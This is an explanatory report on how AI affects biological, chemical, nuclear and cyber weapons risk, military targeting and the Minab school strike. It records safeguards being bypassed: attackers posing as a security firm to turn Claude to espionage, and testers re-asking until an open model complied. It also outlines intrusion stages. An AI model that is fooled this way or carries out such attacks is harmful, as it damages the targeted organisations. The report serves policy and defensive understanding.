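In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed officials next door to the White House, bringing a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. He said a chatbot had provided the recipe. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, use this episode to show how far AI has lowered the barriers to such weapons. According to METR, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

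Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a beginner could use such advice in a laboratory, which neither the briefing nor the test scores had shown. The research group Active Site ran their trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training but no teachers or written protocols, and had to pick the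 right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main test was whether people completed the middle three, which stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

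The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

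The overall result was weak partly because the models made mistakes. They often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the assembly task, and novices were poorly equipped to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI may therefore have helped modestly or not at all, but it probably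 did not triple the chance of success at a typical task.

The trial also covered only part of the production stage. Participants did not have to buy equipment or stock the laboratory, some of their tasks were easier than the real ones, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A participant who passed every task would still have been far from producing a weapon. In other ways, a real attacker might face fewer obstacles, because the participants could not work together, study at home or continue after eight weeks.

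The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that specialists and people with strong forecasting records expected 12 per cent of novices to finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. They overestimated both the novices and the models. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. An increase smaller than the benefit itself makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

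### Later models and people with training

AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, the AI group's answers were about four times as accurate. Scale Labs, which took part in the study, reports that novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

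Automation could narrow that gap. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology with programming, including writing code for laboratory robots, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA correctly. In Massachusetts, so many novices had trouble measuring liquids that the organisers relaxed the rule for moving on to the next task. A robot would do the measuring for them, but an attacker would first have to obtain one, so some of the difficulty would move from production to materials.

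Newer trials have not settled the matter. In November the AI developer Reflection compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Novices used one of the models to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a successful protocol would need. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The evidence is thin because the trial was small, one outlier distorted the results, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

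People with some training may be a greater worry than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. The laboratory trial provides little evidence about them because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. In a 2026 exercise by Anthropic, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease experts' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other teams. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

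The exercise produced only written plans, and they were for defence, but it suggests that AI can give a competent biologist much of the knowledge of a neighbouring speciality. That knowledge would have been useful to a group like Aum, which already had scientists.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. It publishes a system card with each new model, which is an account of the model's tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines the thresholds as follows:

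- CB-1, the lower threshold: the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2, the higher threshold: the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need in order to develop a new kind of catastrophic weapon.

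Anthropic finds it hard to be sure that its recent models have reached CB-1, but it treats them as if they have because it can't rule that out. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because the decision is a precaution and the trial tested older models.

Anthropic has judged all its models so far to be below CB-2, but in June 2026 it called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

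The verdict on Mythos 5.1 relied partly on specialists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The model offered few original ideas and made errors that only a user with considerable expertise could catch.

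Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from a similar exercise in the model's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above that threshold. He also doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

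Those are reasonable complaints. "Replacing scarce experts" is a matter of judgement. One chemist's rating was 0 while two others found the model as good as a specialist, so a slightly different panel might have given a different impression. The company that makes the judgement also sells the model. But Anthropic acts without waiting for certainty, and puts extra restrictions on the biology abilities of Mythos 5.1 even though it judges the model to be below CB-2.

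Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. Fable, the public version, has strong biology safeguards. Mythos has fewer, and organisations doing beneficial research can apply to use it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Biology safeguards are difficult to design because much of biology is dual-use, so the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Fable 5's safeguards blocked so many harmless requests that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It kept the blocks on dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

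### Chemical weapons

AI can add only so much to a chemical attack because chemical agents, unlike contagious viruses, don't multiply. A small amount of a virus could in principle start a pandemic, but a chemical agent harms only the people it reaches. An attacker who wants many deaths therefore has to get the materials, produce a large quantity, handle it without being poisoned or noticed, and find a good way to spread it.

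In the best-known experiment with AI and chemical weapons, in 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, took an AI system that searched for safe drugs and rewarded it for finding toxic compounds instead. Within hours it had generated thousands of candidates. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, whom Bergen quotes, replied that listing chemicals does not mean that anyone can make them or that they would be stable and effective. Drug companies use the same method, and very few of their candidates are viable.

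New poisons would be of limited use to most attackers. The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka consulted noted that many of the old agents already work. They expected AI to be most useful to people with some background in chemistry, for planning a synthesis or getting round export controls. It might lower the barrier slightly for newcomers, but they would still need to scale up production and survive the process.

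There is much less experimental evidence about chemical weapons than about biological ones. The automated tests in the Mythos 5.1 system card all concern biology, and its chemistry ratings come from three people. The view that AI adds little to chemical weapons attacks therefore depends mainly on what specialists expect and on the poor results of Aum and Islamic State, which worked without AI.

### Nuclear weapons

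AI can't make fissile material, and obtaining it remains the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terrorist group has an even chance of producing a workable design but only one chance in 10,000 of obtaining enough material. The chance of both is one in 20,000. Perfect design advice from an AI would raise that only to one in 10,000.

Al-Qaeda was in roughly this position before the attacks of September 2001. Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had been dismissed from Pakistan's nuclear programme, and Mahmood showed him a sketch of how to build a bomb. Bin Laden claimed to have fissile material, but according to Bergen this was almost certainly false, and the group had very probably bought radioactive waste. A chatbot could have provided a better sketch, but without fissile material this would not have brought al-Qaeda any nearer to a bomb.

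Terrorists might gain more from AI if they tried to steal the material. Bajema and Zarka write that AI could help them identify key staff and find weaknesses in physical security. This is ordinary reconnaissance, and guards and locks work against it whether or not the thieves have AI.

A government with engineers, money and a few years can hope to make its own fissile material. This involves a long series of industrial problems, and AI is useful for many of them. The specialists in the survey thought AI could help run and repair an enrichment plant, simulate designs, find suppliers and, together with 3D printing, make some of the parts. They doubted that printing would work for the most sensitive components, such as the plutonium core.

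AI would be most useful to a state trying to build its first nuclear weapons. The established nuclear powers perfected their designs decades ago. They also hold the classified data that a model would need to be much help with design, and public chatbots trained on the internet were not trained on that data. Even for a newcomer, Bajema and Zarka do not expect AI to significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear programme.

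AI might still shorten a state's nuclear weapons programme or make it easier to hide. Bajema and Zarka list smaller factories, fewer staff and less detectable waste among the possible effects of combining AI with new manufacturing methods. A faster or less visible programme would give other governments less time to respond with sanctions or threats. AI could therefore make nuclear weapons easier for a state to get without making any single step much easier.

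### The focus on the lone virus-maker

Much of the research described above is about an untrained person working alone on a virus. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson think that AI companies and the institutions around them focus too much on this "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect organised groups, states and other weapons. A test on viruses is a poor guide to chemical weapons or explosives, because the technical steps are different. Hersman and Nelson complain that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or improvised explosive attacks.

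The emphasis on pandemics makes sense because a contagious virus is the most likely way one person could kill millions. Even a small chance of that may deserve more attention than a larger chance of another attack like the sarin attack in Tokyo. The companies also consider groups to some extent. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns well-resourced teams, and its lower one covers both groups and individuals. The complaint about chemical weapons is more justified, because there has been so little testing.

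The suspicious users Anthropic has caught were also very unlike the lone novice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, includes five biological cases. All five involved researchers, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Some of the researchers belonged to state-backed groups, according to Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026).

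In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. Such work can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the researchers had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the scientists or their countries, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do.

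Five cases from one company can't establish who is most dangerous. Trained scientists may ask questions that are easier to recognise, and a novice who used an open-weight model at home would not appear in any company's records. But the cases show that professionals want this help and will go to some trouble to get it. The Massachusetts trial provides no evidence of how much they would gain.

States are better placed than any of these users because they have laboratories, specialists and secret data, and a state that trains its own model does not have to get past anyone's safeguards. Bajema and Zarka expect states to gain the most from AI, though they add that bureaucracy may slow them down, because experts in AI and experts in weapons rarely work in the same organisation. They also point out that ability does not matter without intent. Governments' interest in biological weapons has shifted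 from the battlefield towards covert, deniable attacks on particular targets, and a test for pandemic risk might not detect AI help with such attacks.

Hersman and Nelson propose that companies and governments pool what they know through joint teams with security clearances. Governments have secret intelligence about who is seeking weapons but do not fully understand the models, while companies can see what their users ask but not who those users are working for. Hersman and Nelson argue that the teams should also watch for smaller plots, because someone who asks an AI about explosives or chemical weapons may be rehearsing for a biological attack.

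## Computer attacks with AI

A computer attack needs little besides a computer and an internet connection, whereas a biological attack needs a laboratory and a nuclear attack needs fissile material. Most of the work in a computer attack is reading, writing and running programs, which AI agents already do well. AI can therefore take over far more of that work than it can in making a biological or nuclear weapon.

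### What an intrusion involves

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an intrusion, or break-in to a computer network, into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, gets into one machine, and sets up a way to stay there. The attacker then obtains passwords or other credentials, gains greater privileges, moves from machine to machine, and reaches the objective, typically control of the whole network.

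Each stage of a computer attack depends on what the attacker found in the previous one. Older chatbots could help with single steps, such as explaining a piece of code, but a person had to connect the steps. An AI agent can try something, read the result and choose the next step itself. Booz Allen writes that a leading model can now complete every stage on a real network. The firm has an interest in that conclusion because it sells cyber services to the American government, but tests by the British government suggest the same.

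People still choose the victims and decide what to do with what the agents steal. In *AI isn’t the biggest cybersecurity problem. People are*, Eadicicco quotes specialists who say that criminals mostly use AI to speed up existing methods. For example, they use it to pick targets from a company's website, open negotiations with an extortion victim, and rebuild malicious websites cheaply.

### How much the models improved in 2026

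The best measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. Taking it over involves 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, the news site The Decoder reported.

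The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody was defending the network and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. This time it planted no way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

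*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

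Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) identifies three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The missing safeguards affect who can use this ability more than whether the model has it, since someone who stole the weights could remove them too. The lack of defenders matters more, because 15 hours is long enough for an alert security team to notice an intruder and shut it out. The setup error makes it hard to know how the models would have done from the intended starting point.

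An outside test found large gains but also many failures. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute thinks its results support the rating. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, without human help, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

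Progress has also been faster than the institute expected. The institute measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

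An attacker can afford to fail often at these prices. If GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, could break into only one real company in fifty at $168 an attempt, each success would still cost about $8,400 in model usage.

### Attacks by people

The first well-documented case of a largely automated intrusion campaign came before any of these tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that the company had detected and stopped. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to a summary of the findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

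The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. This figure does not measure how much of the skill Claude supplied, since people still chose the targets and designed the deception.

In October 2026 attackers compromised the European Commission, reportedly with a tool called Artex. Such tools, originally built for security teams to test their own defences, let AI agents run attacks. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the incident as part of a wider pattern. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and says attackers' costs have fallen largely because of these tools, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold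 access to commercial ones.

The evidence on other cases is thinner. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese government hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August, but does not say how well the tools worked. An IBM report cited by Eadicicco found that AI drove one in four data breaches between February 2025 and March 2026. "Drove" could mean anything from a better-written email to a fully automated break-in, so the figure is weak evidence about agents.

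The attacks the NCSC has seen are much less sophisticated than the ones in the institute's tests. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. But the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Martin quotes the agency's view that ordinary good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. Attackers may not need original research while so many organisations leave old weaknesses open.

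### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

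Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and that some might not release them safely. If the people who maintain widely used software could search it for flaws first, they could fix the worst ones before attackers had the means to find them. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

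Counting flaws does not measure how much safer anyone became, because a flaw stays open until someone writes a fix and users install it. The count also doesn't show that the partners needed Mythos Preview in particular. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

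Mythos Preview was ahead of other leading models only briefly. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 had matched it on the institute's hardest individual tasks, with an average success rate of 71.4 per cent against 68.6, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. This suggests that no single company can keep such an ability out of circulation. Sceptics took it as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, but it supports that conclusion no more strongly. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards, on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

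In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 had, at an estimated $46 a run instead of $85. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. One model occasionally refused a task, but they got past this by asking again.

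If the same lag applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, defenders have until some time between March and June 2027 to prepare for an equally capable model that anyone can download. This estimate is rough because the AI Security Institute warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps.

OpenAI relies on delay, vetting and refusals. In August it postponed Astra after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Days later it offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because ordinary models refused so many of their legitimate requests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports.

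In OpenAI's tests, the public version of Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would work about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so persistence also increases the chance of getting caught.

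### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Defenders may have an advantage because they own the systems. They have full access to their code and can search it for flaws before release, and each repair removes the flaw for every attacker at once. Defenders made many repairs in 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. As of early November, experts had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

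Smaller organisations can benefit too. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform. Among other problems, it found and fixed an error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) recounts the argument, which starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical while defensive ones are political. An attacker who finds a way in can use it immediately, but a hospital that learns of the same weakness may have to test the fix, find a time when staff can do without the system, and persuade someone to pay to replace equipment too old to fix.

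Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a software patch, and attackers need 40 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. The hospital is protected ten days before they can attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, even though it installs patches as quickly as before. Using AI to write the patch in an hour would not help much, because most of the 30 days is spent on other things.

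Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. An attacker whose agent makes one loses a few dollars and tries elsewhere. A hospital's defensive agent that can disconnect machines could shut down a ward by mistake, so a sensible hospital keeps a person in charge and accepts the delay. Chismon does not consider autonomous defences mature enough to rely on.

The NCSC's evidence from the autumn supports Chismon for now. The marked rise in AI-assisted attacks came after months of record patching, and the attackers used weaknesses that defenders already knew how to prevent, so finding another 10,000 flaws would have done little for the victims. AI probably favours a large software company that has good engineers and can update its products remotely. But it favours the attackers when an organisation has neglected the basics, and far more organisations are like that. Today's attack tools are easy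 to detect, but the NCSC warns that this may change if their makers start to prioritise stealth.

### Attribution and repair compared with nuclear weapons

A computer attack is much harder to trace than a nuclear one. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and the composition of nuclear material offers clues to its origin. Knowing that an attacker used Artex does little to identify them, since both criminals and governments use the tool. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems in July until OpenAI came forward.

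AI can make an attack easier to trace when the attacker uses a model hosted by its developer. Anthropic could study GTG-1002 in detail because the group used Claude on a service that Anthropic monitored. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no record with the developer. A government that wanted to retaliate would then have to rely on older kinds of evidence, which take time to gather and which the accused can deny.

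Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but inspectors can tell ordinary reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how highly the uranium is enriched. Computer security has no similar test, because attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it. A ban on models that can find flaws would therefore deprive defenders of this skill, including those who most need to catch up.

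Developers therefore have to decide who may use the skill, and they cannot rely on what users say about themselves. GTG-1002 told Claude that it was a security firm, and many real security firms make similar requests. Project Glasswing avoided the problem by choosing well-known organisations, but the small hospitals and town councils that attackers can most easily break into were not among its launch partners.

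## Misuse by governments and human control of attack decisions

Developers also have to decide what governments may do with their models. A government is much harder to refuse than an anonymous hacker because it can claim legal authority for what it does, keep the details secret and take its business to a rival company. Screening users therefore offers little protection against misuse by governments. Most proposals instead rely on governments to hold themselves to the rule that a person must decide whether to attack.

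### How armies choose targets with AI

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the main American system for planning strikes. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. As Albergotti explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Maven can also suggest targets, rank them, and work out the munitions and fuel that each strike needs. Officers plan strikes by clicking and dragging, and finish in minutes work that used to take hours or days.

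Unlike moving targets, fixed sites such as naval bases go on a list that the United States has built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helps with targets that move or that nobody had identified before.

AI seems to have had a wider role in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day.

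Many people share responsibility for a target, including the analyst who describes the site, the staff who maintain the database, the officer who sets the coordinates, the reviewer and the commander. Each of them can assume that the others have done their jobs, and that assumption is more dangerous when they are rushed. Suppose that five of the 1,000 sites on a list are there by mistake. Reviewers who catch 90% of mistakes will miss an average of one in every two lists. If they have less time and catch only half, they will miss an average of 2.5 per list, even though a commander still approves every strike.

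### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, while Iranian authorities recorded 168. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that American officers had set the coordinates using outdated data.

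How much AI contributed to the strike is disputed. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, blame Maven and the people who deferred to it. Drawing on a Military Times investigation, they write that Maven had processed old data in which the school was still a military compound. According to a later Bloomberg report, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the military's internal review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

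Others blamed people. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources thought the base had probably been on the old target list for years. Albergotti thought AI might have prevented the strike, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision.

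These accounts are mostly consistent. The original mistake was human. According to a Los Angeles Times report recounted by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but colleagues missed the note, and the military's systems did not share information. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven then turned the old mistake into a recommendation that busy staff were inclined to trust.

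Better image recognition alone might not have helped in Minab, because the missiles hit the building on the target list and the list misidentified it. Maven was, however, less accurate than human analysts. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times.

On the evidence so far, negligence is the best description of the Minab school strike. Misuse is deliberate, and no published evidence shows that anyone involved knew the building was a school. But "error" is too kind a word. Three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the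 site, and linked this to staff cuts. Human Rights Watch concluded that the attack violated the laws of war and "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). The planners could still have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school, if their records were wrong about its use.

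One reason to leave attack decisions to people is that someone can be held responsible for a mistake. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school. According to KEYT, lawmakers say that an independent officer submitted a first report in April and that Central Command has held it since. By late October, almost eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

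### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the military's use of Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February, the day before the war began, to agree, but Anthropic refused.

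The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should set limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine these into detailed profiles of millions of people. Anthropic also thought that current models were too unreliable to choose targets on their own.

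President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a separate supply-chain designation stand while it considered the case. Neither provisional ruling settled who may set the limits.

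American forces were still using Claude through Maven when they attacked Iran the next day. Anthropic's two limits would not have kept Claude out of the planning for that attack even if the Pentagon had accepted both, because people approved the targets.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Some of these weapons have existed for decades, such as warship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The debate is mainly about weapons that would choose human targets, especially where civilians live.

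UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and an expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to agree on what an instrument might contain. The year is almost over, and there is no treaty. The talks work by consensus, so any government can block them. Wan and colleagues say the states most active in developing autonomous weapons are the ones blocking them.

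Wan and colleagues suggest negotiating a treaty outside the convention, where objectors could not veto it. In 2007 a group of states that wanted to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, grew frustrated with vetoes under the same convention and started their own talks. They set a deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups, and 111 states signed the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably also leave out the armies that matter most, at least at first. Wan and colleagues think it would still be worthwhile, because the cluster munitions treaty has damaged the reputation of countries that use the weapons.

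Maas, Matteucci and Cooke saw a significantly greater risk of catastrophe in the use of AI in and around nuclear forces than in swarms of autonomous weapons. They judged it unlikely that such swarms would kill at least a million people across several regions in the near term, because swarms are too expensive compared with existing weapons of mass destruction.

### Whether a government would let AI launch nuclear weapons

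Peter Singer, a writer on technology and war (not the philosopher of the same name), thinks people worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Singer argues that no government is likely to let AI make that decision. An enemy could try to fool the system with false data, and developers have no data from nuclear wars to train it on. Above all, political leaders trust their own judgement and will not give up the most important decision they could face. Singer expects dictators to be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

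Armies also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in ordinary fighting. In Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, and AI helped find hidden launchers, attack them and check the results. Nuclear targets, by contrast, are mostly large and chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

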